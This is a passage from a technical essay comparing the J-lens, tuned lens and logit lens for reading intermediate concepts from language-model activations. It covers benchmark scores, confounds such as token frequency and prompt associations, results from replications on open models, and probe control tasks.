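The tuned lens showed "red" early on the Mars prompt, from 38% of the depth onward, and it showed predictions of the output on other prompts too. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens showed the next letter. On a rhyming couplet and on a face drawn in text characters, it showed whitespace. The expected concepts "Mars", "big" and "nine" appeared in some layers, but they ranked below predictions of the output. Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the weaknesses of the older lenses, so the six test sets are better evidence of how often this happens.

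The tuned lens's training objective, which minimises KL divergence from the model's final output, accounts for much of this. Suppose the final output gives "red" a probability close to 1. The divergence is then about $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the lens gives to "red". A readout with "Mars" at 0.6 and "red" at 0.3 has a loss of 1.20, while a readout with "red" at 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The loss penalises any probability on "Mars", even if the model is representing Mars at that layer.

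The tuned lens can also show "red" before the model has worked out the answer. Gurnee and colleagues think that early activations already indicate what kind of token will come, and that the tuned lens then shows the most likely token of that kind. In the Mars prompt, the word "color" might be enough to produce "red". One could check by asking about the eighth planet instead. If the tuned lens still showed "red" at 38%, the reading would not depend on Mars.

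The lenses' tendency to report the next token would also explain the near-zero scores on association and poetry. Researchers read those prompts at a period and at a line break, where the next token gives very little information about the concept, so a lens that reports it is unlikely to show a concept such as "fame".

It is less obvious why the J-lens avoids the problem, because in theory it is also close to a predictor of the model's final state. The link is a result called Stein's lemma. If $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and $g$ is a differentiable function of $x$, then

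$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right] = \text{Cov}(g, x)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The left side is an average Jacobian, and the right side is the matrix that least-squares regression would give for predicting $g$ from $x$. If $x$ is the activation and $g$ is the final vector, the J-lens would be the best linear predictor of the final vector. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this kind of argument to connect the J-lens to the optimal linear readout, and works out how the two differ when activations are not Gaussian and the later layers are not linear.

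Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold even when the J-lens is restricted to the present token. The J-lens normally includes effects on later tokens, while the tuned lens predicts only the next one, but this difference may not explain why the two lenses behave so differently.

The more likely reason is that the tuned lens learns from correlations. A fitted map can use anything in the activation that correlates with the output, whereas a derivative picks up only what would change the output. Gurnee and colleagues also built a template lens, which derives a direction for a word from passages that lead up to that word. It would approximate the J-lens under the assumptions of Stein's lemma, but in practice it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. This suggests that the fitting is the cause.

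### Predicting the next token

Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely each lens agrees with the model's own next-token prediction at each layer, using KL divergence, entropy and the share of cases where the top tokens match. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens was the worst, and through most of the network its KL divergence was higher than the logit lens's.

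They regard this as a feature of the J-lens, since the directions that predicted the output best were not the ones that showed the intermediates best or had the largest effects in their interventions. One might suspect them of explaining away a bad result. However, the two tests do pull against each other by design. The benchmark includes only prompts where the intermediate differs from the output, and at any one layer only one token can rank first. If $a$ is the share of prompts where the intermediate is on top at that layer, and $b$ is the share where the output is, then

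$$a + b \leq 1$$

A lens that ranked Mars first in every middle layer would get a perfect score on the first test and zero on the second in those layers. Which lens scores better therefore depends on the metric, so researchers need a metric that fits their question. The tuned lens is better for finding when the model settles on "red", though an early "red" may be a guess from the type of question. Next-token agreement is the wrong metric for testing whether a lens can find Mars.

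The same distinction helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tracked the rank of the correct answer, not of an intermediate step, and found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer.

The J-lens isn't always worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token, though. *JLence*, an unreviewed reimplementation on four small open models, measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens was ahead at layer 19, with 10.7% against 2.7%, and on Gemma-2-9b it was ahead from layer 19 to layer 26 before the logit lens overtook it. These results don't strictly contradict the KL result on Claude, because KL divergence depends on the whole distribution and heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a lens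 can match the top token more often and still have a worse KL.

### How much does the fitting recipe matter?

Two researchers who say they used the J-lens may have used different matrices. The usual formula takes derivatives of the final layer's vector, but for Sonnet 4.5 Gurnee and colleagues used the penultimate layer's. They observed that including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts, and suggest this is because that layer mostly adjusts the next-token probabilities and carries less meaning.

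Another variant froze the attention pattern. A small change to an activation can affect later positions by changing what information attention moves to them or which positions it moves information from. Freezing the pattern removes the second effect. Other variants used the median Jacobian instead of the mean, left out prompts with unusually large Jacobians, or skipped the first few tokens of each text.

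Recovery of intermediates on Sonnet 4.5 changed little across five lens recipes, each with a mean and a median version. The mean version with the penultimate target did slightly better. Freezing attention could increase the effect of ablating a lens vector, so the best recipe for reading may not be the best for intervening.

Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000. The J-lens beat both older lenses with as few as 10, and further prompts brought modest improvements. The amount of data in each prompt helps explain why so few were enough. A sequence of 128 tokens has up to 8,256 pairs of a source position and a target position at or after it, so ten sequences can have over 80,000. The pairs within a sequence are far from independent, but averaging over them still removes much of the noise. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens*, a post on the Alignment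 Forum, used only 25 sequences for a J-lens on Qwen3.6-27B, with the penultimate layer as its target.

Choosing which pairs of positions to average may matter more than adding prompts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, reports that Yan and colleagues (2026) kept only the pairs with the largest Jacobian norms. Compared with the ordinary J-lens, the readouts contained fewer irrelevant tokens and showed some intermediate concepts at earlier layers. An any-layer score would not reflect the earlier appearance unless the concept's best rank also improved.

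This tolerance for different recipes also makes mistakes hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, an unreviewed set of lenses for an open model, came after four failed attempts. In one, the author captured the vector entering each layer instead of the vector leaving it. The resulting lens had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, and the difference could easily pass for noise. Another mistake was including the last position of each text as a source. That position has no later positions to affect, so its Jacobian is close to the identity matrix and pulls the average towards the logit lens.

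All four versions gave plausible readouts, and the author found the errors only by comparing the matrices with the published ones. A plausible list of words is therefore poor evidence that the lens was fitted correctly. Published lenses also differ in their target layer, which matters when comparing scores between studies. The *jacobian lens* folder on Hugging Face contains versions with alternative targets, each fitted to 100 prompts.

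### Results on open models

Anthropic's models are closed, so outsiders have had to test the J-lens on other models. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reports that the core claims replicated on Qwen3.6-27B. In the reviewers' experience, the logit lens works but the J-lens works better. Anthropic also collected a commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model.

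The most detailed figures come from a much smaller model. *The Jacobian lens*, an unreviewed web page, reports a test of Qwen3.5-0.8B on the same six sets of prompts. Its author fitted the lens to 100 passages from Wikipedia, with the final layer as the target, and scored each concept by its best rank over layers 1 to 23. The areas were:

| Set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
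| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens again scores highest on every set. On multihop prompts it scores twice as high as the logit lens here, compared with only a modest lead on Sonnet 4.5. On poetry it barely leads here, although its lead on Sonnet was substantial. The two lowest scores reflect very little recovery, since a lens would get 0.053 by ranking about one concept in twenty first and missing all the others.

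When a lens finds no rhyme plan in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the lens may have missed the plan, or the model may not plan rhymes at all. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The score uses only each concept's best rank, so it is the same whether the concept stays at that rank for one layer or for fifteen. A higher area therefore doesn't show that concepts become readable earlier and in more layers, as the page says it does. In a separate measurement of where the J-lens helps, it ranked 15.8% of concepts better than the logit lens did in the early layers, and this share peaked at 59.5% at layer 17 of 24. Even there, the J-lens did not improve the rank of about two concepts in five.

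*JLence* reports more striking results, but from a single prompt, which asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. On Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, with "France" just behind it, while the logit lens didn't rank "Paris" first until layer 31. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" in the top five by layers 7 to 13, where the logit lens ranked it in the hundreds or thousands. Results for the other two models were weaker at comparable depths. On Gemma-2-2b, for instance, "Paris" ranked only around 89th at layers 7 and 8, so anyone reading just the top ten would miss it.

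This is also a weak test of two-step reasoning. The intermediate is "France" and the answer is "Paris", but the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so the model could go straight from the tower to the answer. An early "Paris" shouldn't automatically count in favour of the J-lens if an early "red" counts against the tuned lens.

How much the J-lens adds also depends on the model's design. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies it to models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. One prompt required the model to describe a sport without naming it. In one model, the J-lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54 at layer 42, while the logit lens showed fragments of punctuation. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word weakly throughout, and the J-lens mainly made it stand out. These are single readouts that the researchers picked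 as characteristic, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure its size. They fit the theory that the logit lens should work well whenever a model's intermediate activations are already in the coordinates of its output.

### Which concept should the model have computed?

Every score above depends on an assumption about which concepts the model computes. Researchers expect "Mars" because a person would think of Mars before answering "red". But a model trained on many descriptions of the red fourth planet might connect "fourth", "planet" and "color" directly to "red". The benchmark would then record a miss even though there was no "Mars" for the lens to find.

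The other sets involve similar assumptions. "Dog" and "log" both rhyme with "fog", so the model may compute a valid rhyme other than the target. In the multilingual set, the target for a Spanish prompt is the English word "small", which is reasonable only if the model represents the concept in English. That is doubtful for Qwen models. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* finds that the informative tokens in Qwen3.6-27B's readouts are often Chinese, and a benchmark that accepts only English words could miss them.

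A French prompt on the page *The Jacobian lens* shows how much the result can depend on which concept the experimenter chooses to look for. The prompt asks for the season after summer ("La saison après l'été est l'"). In the small Qwen model, the best ranks were 2 for "season", 9 for "autumn" and 12 for "summer". With a cutoff of ten, the lens succeeds for "season" or "autumn" and fails for "summer". "Season" is hardly an intermediate step, since it only translates a word in the prompt. "Autumn" made the top ten even though the model went on to give the correct answer, "automne", a probability of only 0.02, compared with 0.67 for "année" (year).

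For its multihop and multilingual sets, the R-lens post keeps only questions that the model answers correctly. This filter would remove this last case, but not the case where the model reaches "red" without going through Mars, because the answer there is also correct.

The assumption can be put into a formula. Let $c$ be the share of prompts on which the model really computes the expected concept, $s$ the share of those on which the lens finds it, and $f$ the share of the remaining prompts on which the concept ranks high anyway. Then

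$$\text{pass@}k = c\,s + (1 - c)\,f$$

The benchmark measures only the total, so a score of 60% could come from a model that computes every concept and a lens that finds 60% of them ($c = 1$, $s = 0.6$). It could also come from a model that computes half of the concepts and a lens that finds 90% of those, with false hits on 30% of the half the model doesn't compute.

Comparisons between lenses on the same prompts and model are more trustworthy than the scores themselves because $c$ is fixed. But a lens can still score higher than another either by finding more of the concepts the model computed (a higher $s$) or by more often ranking the expected word highly when the model did not compute the concept (a higher $f$).

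## What can rank a concept highly when the model has not computed it?

In the formula above, $f$ is the share of prompts on which the expected concept ranks high even though the model did not compute it. Some of these false hits occur because a word has a higher baseline score on every prompt, as common words do compared with rare ones. Others occur because a word in the prompt can raise the scores of related words, whether or not the model needs them for its answer.

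### Background score

In models with RMS normalisation, a token's rank depends only on the inner product of its lens vector with the activation. GPT-2 uses an older kind of normalisation, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the vector's entries and then adds a learned vector $\beta$. The subtraction is linear, so the lens vector can absorb it. The added vector gives each token a fixed bias, $b_w = \langle u_w, \beta \rangle$, where $u_w$ is the token's row in the unembedding. The score is then

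$$s(w) = \frac{\langle d_\ell(w),\, h_\ell \rangle}{r} + b_w$$

where $r$ is a scale that all tokens share.

Now let $\mu_\ell$ be the layer's average activation over many prompts, and let $\delta_\ell = h_\ell - \mu_\ell$ be the current prompt's deviation from it. Because the inner product is linear, the score splits into two parts:

$$s(w) = \underbrace{\frac{\langle d_\ell(w),\, \mu_\ell \rangle}{r} + b_w}_{\text{background score } B(w)} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\langle d_\ell(w),\, \delta_\ell \rangle}{r}}_{\text{prompt-specific score } P(w)}$$

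The deviations average to zero, so a word's background score is its average score over all prompts, provided that $r$ stays about the same. (With RMS normalisation, there is no bias, and $r$ only stretches or shrinks the whole list, so the background puts the tokens in the same order on every prompt. With LayerNorm, a larger $r$ gives the bias more weight.)

"Mars" ranks above another token $v$ only if its advantage on this prompt is larger than its handicap in the background:

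$$P(\text{Mars}) - P(v) > B(v) - B(\text{Mars})$$

The next table has invented scores for the Mars prompt and for "The chemical formula of the liquid that falls as rain is", where the expected intermediate is "water". Suppose the model works out Mars on the first prompt but produces the formula on the second without representing water.

| Token | Background | Mars prompt adds | Total | Rain prompt adds | Total |
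|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| water | 7.5 | 0.1 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Mars | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Neptune | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

On the Mars prompt, "Mars" gains far more than any other word but ranks third, behind "the" and "water". On the rain prompt, "water" gains nothing but ranks second. "Mars", which the model computed, therefore gets a reciprocal rank of 0.33, while "water", which it did not compute on the rain prompt, gets 0.5. Pass@2 counts "water" as a hit and "Mars" as a miss. "Water" also ranks second on the Mars prompt, but a benchmark score would not show this, because each prompt is checked only for its own expected word.

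A set of prompts whose expected concepts are common words can score higher than a set with rare ones, even if the model computes both equally often. Word frequency is probably not the main reason the six sets of prompts used to test the J-lens scored differently, because on the small Qwen model the poetry set, with targets such as "dog", scored lowest, and the typo set, with targets such as "restaurant", scored highest. Within a set, though, a few common targets could account for much of a low score.

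### Where the background comes from

Much of it probably reflects how common each token is. Consider a model that knows nothing about the prompt and has to give the same prediction every time. Its training loss is lowest if it predicts each token in proportion to its frequency $p(w)$, and since softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, the scores that do this are

$$s(w) = \ln p(w) + \text{constant}$$

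If "the" makes up 5% of a text and "Mars" 0.001%, a model that predicted words from their frequency alone would score "the" $\ln 5{,}000 \approx 8.5$ points higher. Real models also use the prompt, but they can still store this default advantage in the final bias and the average activation, which don't depend on the prompt. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) treats the bias $\langle u_w, \beta \rangle$ as a statistic related to how likely the model is to generate each token.

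*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) looks for the same information in the unembedding matrix. Singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into directions and orders them by how strongly the matrix responds to each. The paper removes these directions from an activation one at a time and adds up the changes in the scores of the most frequent tokens. Removing directions at the edge of the ordering changes the scores of frequent tokens much more than those of rare or randomly chosen ones. An average activation with a large component along such a direction would therefore raise the scores of frequent tokens as a group.

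The effect seems to be strongest in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that the ten most common tokens dominate the top predictions in early layers, and that rarer words that suit the context replace them in later layers. The paper explains this as the model making statistical guesses while it has little information.

Some of those guesses may come from the lens instead. The paper favours the tuned lens for early layers. This lens has a learned constant $b_\ell$, which adds $\langle \Gamma u_w, b_\ell \rangle / r$ to the score of each token $w$, whatever the activation. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this constant accounted for nearly all the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens, including the tuned lens's advantage at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens as ignoring its input at this depth.

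The J-lens has no learned constant, but the average activation can have much the same effect. In the LessWrong comment thread *a global workspace in language models*, readers who tried the J-lens on open models reported odd words in early layers that seemed unrelated to the topic or the position in the text. If the deviation $\delta_\ell$ has almost no effect on the lens scores at some layer, the ranking is just the background ranking, and the same words appear everywhere. This is a simpler explanation than one reader's suggestion that training might have taught the model to avoid these words.

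Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem with their template lens, which finds a direction for each word from passages that lead up to it. A few words kept ranking near the top on transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. The lens already subtracts the average of the other words' vectors from each word's vector, but a centred vector can still have a large inner product with the average activation. The researchers removed these words from the vocabulary, which worked, though they concede it isn't a principled solution.

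Outlier dimensions, a few coordinates of the residual stream with values far larger than the rest, can also rank a concept highly. Suppose one coordinate is around 1,000 on every prompt while the others are around 1. A token whose lens vector has an entry of 0.01 at that coordinate always gets about 10 points from it, more than "Mars" gained from the model working out the planet in the example above. The tokens raised this way may have nothing in common except that small entry.

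A word can also reach the top by accident because its lens vector is long. Doubling the vector's length doubles the swings in the word's score from prompt to prompt, in both directions, and pass@k counts the upward swings that reach the top k but ignores the downward ones. If scores follow a normal distribution and a word must score 4 points above its average to reach the top ten, a word with a standard deviation of 1 gets there about 3 times in 100,000, and one with a standard deviation of 2 about 2,300 times. Unlike background score, these swings average out to zero, so subtracting each word's average would not remove them.

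It is unclear which words benefit from longer vectors. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* suggests that English tokens might have longer unembedding rows because they are more likely, which would help explain why English words appear in readouts of prompts in other languages. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* instead reports that less likely tokens have longer rows. The review's suggestion is a guess, so the measurement should count for more, but the length of a lens vector also depends on the Jacobian and could follow a different pattern.

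### The GPT-2 replication

The failed replication on GPT-2 shows how much these effects can distort a rank score. Its author compared the J-lens with the logit lens on 60 prompts, using the median rank of the model's own next-token prediction. On GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the J-lens gave a worse median rank than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout.

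The implementation appears sound. With the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched the effects of real changes to the network to within one part in a million. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 16 tokens of each sequence improved the average early-layer median from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408, but the J-lens still did worse at every layer.

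The author then tested whether token frequency explained the scores. Across a sample of 300,000 tokens, the final bias correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Both lenses include this bias, and both did much worse without it. At the lowest layer, the logit lens's median rank went from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. Randomly ordering the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give a median rank of about 25,000. The J-lens therefore did worse than chance without the bias, so its apparently modest performance at that layer had depended on the bias.

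However, the J-lens still scored lower than the other lens at all 11 layers after the subtraction. A bias that two lenses share can inflate both scores without explaining why one lens scores higher.

The sparsified lens, which scored best at 7 of the 11 layers with filler, went wrong in a different way. It kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, and these belonged to two of the three outlier dimensions that earlier research had identified in GPT-2. It kept them because they were large, not because they carried information about the prompt.

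A lens that ignores the prompt can still do well on median rank if it always puts common tokens first. Suppose it ranks all tokens by how often they appear in text. Half of the time, the next token is one of the most common tokens that together make up half of the text, so the median rank is the number of those tokens. In ordinary English, about a hundred words make up half of the text. Such a lens could therefore have a median rank in the low hundreds, better than the 408 that the J-lens reached after tuning.

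The replication is much weaker evidence against the J-lens itself. The author is a self-described beginner who wrote the code with AI help. The largest model tested, GPT-2 medium, has 355 million parameters. The author counts one of 23 layers as a win for the J-lens, but the median ranks there were 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which is no real difference. GPT-2 also suits the logit lens unusually well, as Belrose and colleagues observed. The main test was predicting the next token, which the J-lens was not built for.

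The author also tested how well the lenses predicted each of the next five tokens, which is closer to what the J-lens is for. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats (units of log probability) on GPT-2 small and by 5 to 7 on GPT-2 medium. This result is harder to dismiss than the others, and it suggests the J-lens works poorly on these models. But none of the tests checked for an intermediate concept like Mars, so they don't show how well the lens recovers such concepts.

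### What the prompt's own words add

Frequent filler is easy to spot in a readout. It is harder to notice when a plausible word ranks high because of something in the prompt that has little to do with the model's reasoning. The deviation $\delta_\ell$ contains everything about the activation that is particular to the prompt, which one can roughly divide into three parts:

$$\delta_\ell = \delta_{\text{echo}} + \delta_{\text{association}} + \delta_{\text{computed}}$$

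The echo comes from words in the prompt, the association from facts and words that the model has stored with those words, and the rest from what the model works out by combining them. Each part adds its own inner product to the score, but the readout shows only the sum. Removing the background score would leave all three parts in the score.

An echo is the simplest of these to produce. Gurnee and colleagues had a model copy an unrelated sentence. Some prompts also told it to concentrate on a concept, while others only mentioned the concept. For instances of a category, such as a kind of fruit, and for arithmetic, a mention alone brought the target to first place somewhere in the readout on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on the target raised that rate only a little, and telling it not to think about the target produced about the same rate as a mention.

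The rate was close to zero without a mention or an instruction, so background score does not explain why these words ranked first. The concept entered the activations from the prompt and was readable while the model did a task that did not require it.

The model has some control over this. When the prompt described the concept as irrelevant instead of forbidding it, the target appeared much less often than with a bare mention, though still more often than with no mention. A reader in the LessWrong thread found something similar in an informal test on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reader asked the model to think of ocean creatures during the first part of a sentence and land animals during the rest. The readouts shifted from one to the other at roughly the requested point, with some overlap. Both kinds of animal should have appeared throughout if the words had simply leaked from the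 prompt. The reader notes that the test had no proper controls.

A better way to rule out an echo is to compare two words that the prompt mentions equally. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat or switch. The readout at the final full stop showed "repeat" and "continuation" when the outcome was happy, and "switch" and "change" when it was sad. An echo would have raised both strategies in both cases, so the difference must come from something the model did with the outcome. Associations between "happy" and "repeat" could contribute, but they seem unlikely to be strong enough on their own.

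Another commenter on the thread tested whether the lens adds anything to the text that the model reads and writes. The commenter gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, and used J-lens readouts at layer 20 to detect when the model had followed the hint. The commenter excluded every example in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On 282 held-out examples, the lens did no better than a program that counted words in the transcript. The test covered only one small model and one behaviour, but it suggests that a readout may carry no more information than the text.

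### Associations

Leaving the expected word out of the prompt ensures that it can't rank highly just because it appeared there, but it can still rank highly through its association with other words in the prompt. For example, "Eiffel" will probably raise the rank of "France" whether the prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands or for the tower's height. A high rank for "France" on the first question therefore doesn't by itself show that the model computed which country the question meant.

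*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains why a model might retrieve concepts that it doesn't end up using. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model recognises the name at "Jordan" and retrieves facts about him there. The words showing that the sentence is about his sport come later, so the model retrieves "Chicago" along with "basketball", and later layers select what is relevant. A lens applied at "Jordan" could show both words, and the review expects readouts in general to have many false positives.

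Word associations can explain a high rank more fully for some prompts than for others. In "the animal that spins webs", the word "webs" alone points strongly to "spider". In the Mars prompt, "planet" raises the ranks of all the planets, and a model needs "fourth" to choose between them. A high rank for "Mars" is therefore better evidence of a computation than a high rank for "spider", though a model could also have stored the link between the phrase "fourth planet" and "Mars".

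A question can raise the ranks of its own possible answers in the same way. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage that led up to an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readouts of the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions. They conclude that the question determines whether the label becomes readable. But the phrase "part of speech" is associated with "noun" and "verb" as well as "adjective". If all three rose together, the label's appearance would reflect the wording of the question more than any analysis of the passage. The ranks of "noun" and "verb" would show whether this happened.

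Related words can also share part of their lens vectors. The review considers this possibility for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Perhaps the model never identifies the country. It might instead combine a general sense of Frenchness, which it gets from "champagne", with the fact that the question asks for a capital, and arrive at "Paris" directly. To see what a lens would show, let $f$, $i$ and $g$ stand for French, Italian and German, $k$ for "is a capital" and $n$ for "is a country", all at right angles to one another and of length 1. Suppose the lens vectors are

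$$d(\text{Paris}) = f + k, \quad d(\text{France}) = f + n, \quad d(\text{Rome}) = i + k, \quad d(\text{Germany}) = g + n$$

and the activation is $h = f + k$. Then "Paris" scores 2, "France" and "Rome" score 1, and "Germany" scores 0. "France" ties for second place although the activation contains nothing about countries. A benchmark would count that as a successful recovery of the intermediate.

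The review doubts that the shared-direction account is usually right, because of the swap experiments. Swapping the intermediate changed the answer at earlier layers than swapping the answer itself did, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the two shared a direction, both swaps should have similar effects at the same depth. But the review also reports that the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts in Qwen3.6-27B. The shared-direction account may be right for some prompts and wrong for others, and the rank of "France" does not distinguish the two cases.

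### When the answer appears before the intermediate

If a model works through a question one step at a time, the intermediate answers should become readable before the final one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Layer-Order Inversion*, 2026) tested this on questions that require up to four steps, or hops, such as going from a person to an employer, a city and then a country. They used only questions for which GPT-J-6B or Llama 3 8B got both the final answer and every single-hop fact right.

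The researchers used a method called Patchscopes rather than a lens. It takes an activation from the original question, inserts it in place of the last word of another prompt, and lets the model continue. The other prompt lists a few names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") before that last word, so the model continues by describing whatever the inserted activation represents. If the description mentions an entity, that entity counts as decodable at the layer the activation came from. The researchers recorded the earliest such layer for each entity, both at the last token of the question's subject and at the last token of the whole question.

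The table shows the results for Llama 3. The last column covers only questions for which both entities were decodable.

| Hops | Average earliest layer of the first intermediate, at the subject | Average earliest layer of the answer, at the last token | Share of questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% of 258 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% of 185 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% of 116 |

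The average order matches a step-by-step account on two-hop questions but is almost exactly backwards at the last token on four-hop questions. In Llama 3, the first intermediate appeared there at layer 19.43 on average, the next two at 13.18 and 6.08, and the answer at 4.24. GPT-J showed the same backwards order. Llama 3's answers also appeared earlier than the first intermediate did at the subject, whereas GPT-J's appeared later (layer 9.47 against 5.37).

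Liu and colleagues propose that the model doesn't follow a single chain. Its early layers recall many facts that the question makes likely, including some from later hops, and attention in deeper layers extracts the relevant ones. They write the probability of the answer $e_n$ to question $x$ as a sum over possible paths $\pi$:

$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

A model can reach an answer by working through every intermediate concept, and it can also recall the answer directly from the wording of the question. An intermediate concept can be readable even when direct recall contributes most of the answer's probability.

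Some of the early answers could be accidents. The researchers acknowledge that Patchscopes tends to produce noise in early layers, often including frequent entities such as countries and cities. This noise especially affects the measurement of the earliest layer where an answer appears, because a single accidental match is enough to set it. If a country has a 5% chance of appearing at each layer and a person's name has a 0.1% chance, the chance of an accidental match within five independent layers is 23% for the country and 0.5% for the person. Longer chains may also be more likely to end in a common entity, which would make the reversal grow with the number of hops.

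To check, they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The answer still came first on average for Llama 3's four-hop questions, by 5.76 to 5.93 with one version of the filter and by 5.10 to 5.88 with the other. This makes pure noise a less likely explanation, but the margins are small, and a filter that keeps outputs similar to the question would also keep words associated with it.

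They also tested whether the early activity affected the answer. They replaced single activations with those from a run with noise added to the subject, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, early layers had a larger effect at the last few tokens than at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the effect at the last few tokens was much smaller than at the subject. So Llama 3, which showed the clearest reversal, depended less on the early activity at the end of the question. The answer may be readable there without contributing much to the model's output.

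This makes it risky to treat the order of words in a readout as a record of steps. Any-layer scores such as pass@k don't depend on order, so "Mars" gets full credit even if it first appears after "red", when it may be only an association with the red planet. The sum that produced 21, then 42, then 49 in Claude Opus 4.5 is better evidence that the steps happened in order, because a model is unlikely to have stored 49 with that particular string of numbers. A direct path is much more plausible for facts that often occur together in text.

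### Is retrieval part of the computation?

Someone could object that a model can compute a concept by retrieving it through association. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the model finds Michael Jordan's sport by looking up everything about him. Similarly, if "Eiffel" brings up "France" and later layers use "France" to find the capital, then retrieving "France" was the first hop of the computation, even though it took only a single association.

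The objection seems right when later layers use what the model retrieved. "France" would then meet all three conditions for a computed intermediate, since the activation encodes it, the model derived it from "Eiffel", and the answer depends on it. An intermediate can count even if the inference is easy.

The model also retrieves concepts that it doesn't use, and they can rank as high as the ones it does. For the question about Jordan's sport, "Chicago" may be as readable at his name as "basketball" is. If the question had been about the city he played for, the model would have used "Chicago" instead of "basketball", but the readout at "Jordan" would be the same, because the model processes his name before the rest of the sentence.

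## Which controls separate computed concepts from background structure?

A readout score is easier to interpret alongside a second score from a case that doesn't require the model to compute the concept. If a concept such as "Mars" ranks just as high there, the original score is poor evidence that the model computed it. Researchers can make many of these comparisons, called controls, using only the model's activations.

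### Control tasks for probes

The best-known control comes from research on probes. By the late 2010s, probes could label parts of speech with about 97% accuracy, but a probe is itself a learner, and it might have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could learn by itself. They drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. "Planet" might be a verb in every sentence. A probe can get such labels right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

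$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent layers instead of a transformer. These are the results for its first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
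| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real labels. The probe with the large hidden layer beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on those labels, but by more than 21 points on control labels, which have nothing to do with grammar. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the control labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%). Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did.

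High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeded by memorising words. Barez and colleagues also take it as a sign that the representation encodes the property itself. That seems too strong, because a probe could label a word as a noun using only a correlate, such as information in the activation that "the" came before it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control itself. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. This makes the control easier than real grammar in one respect and unlike natural language in general.

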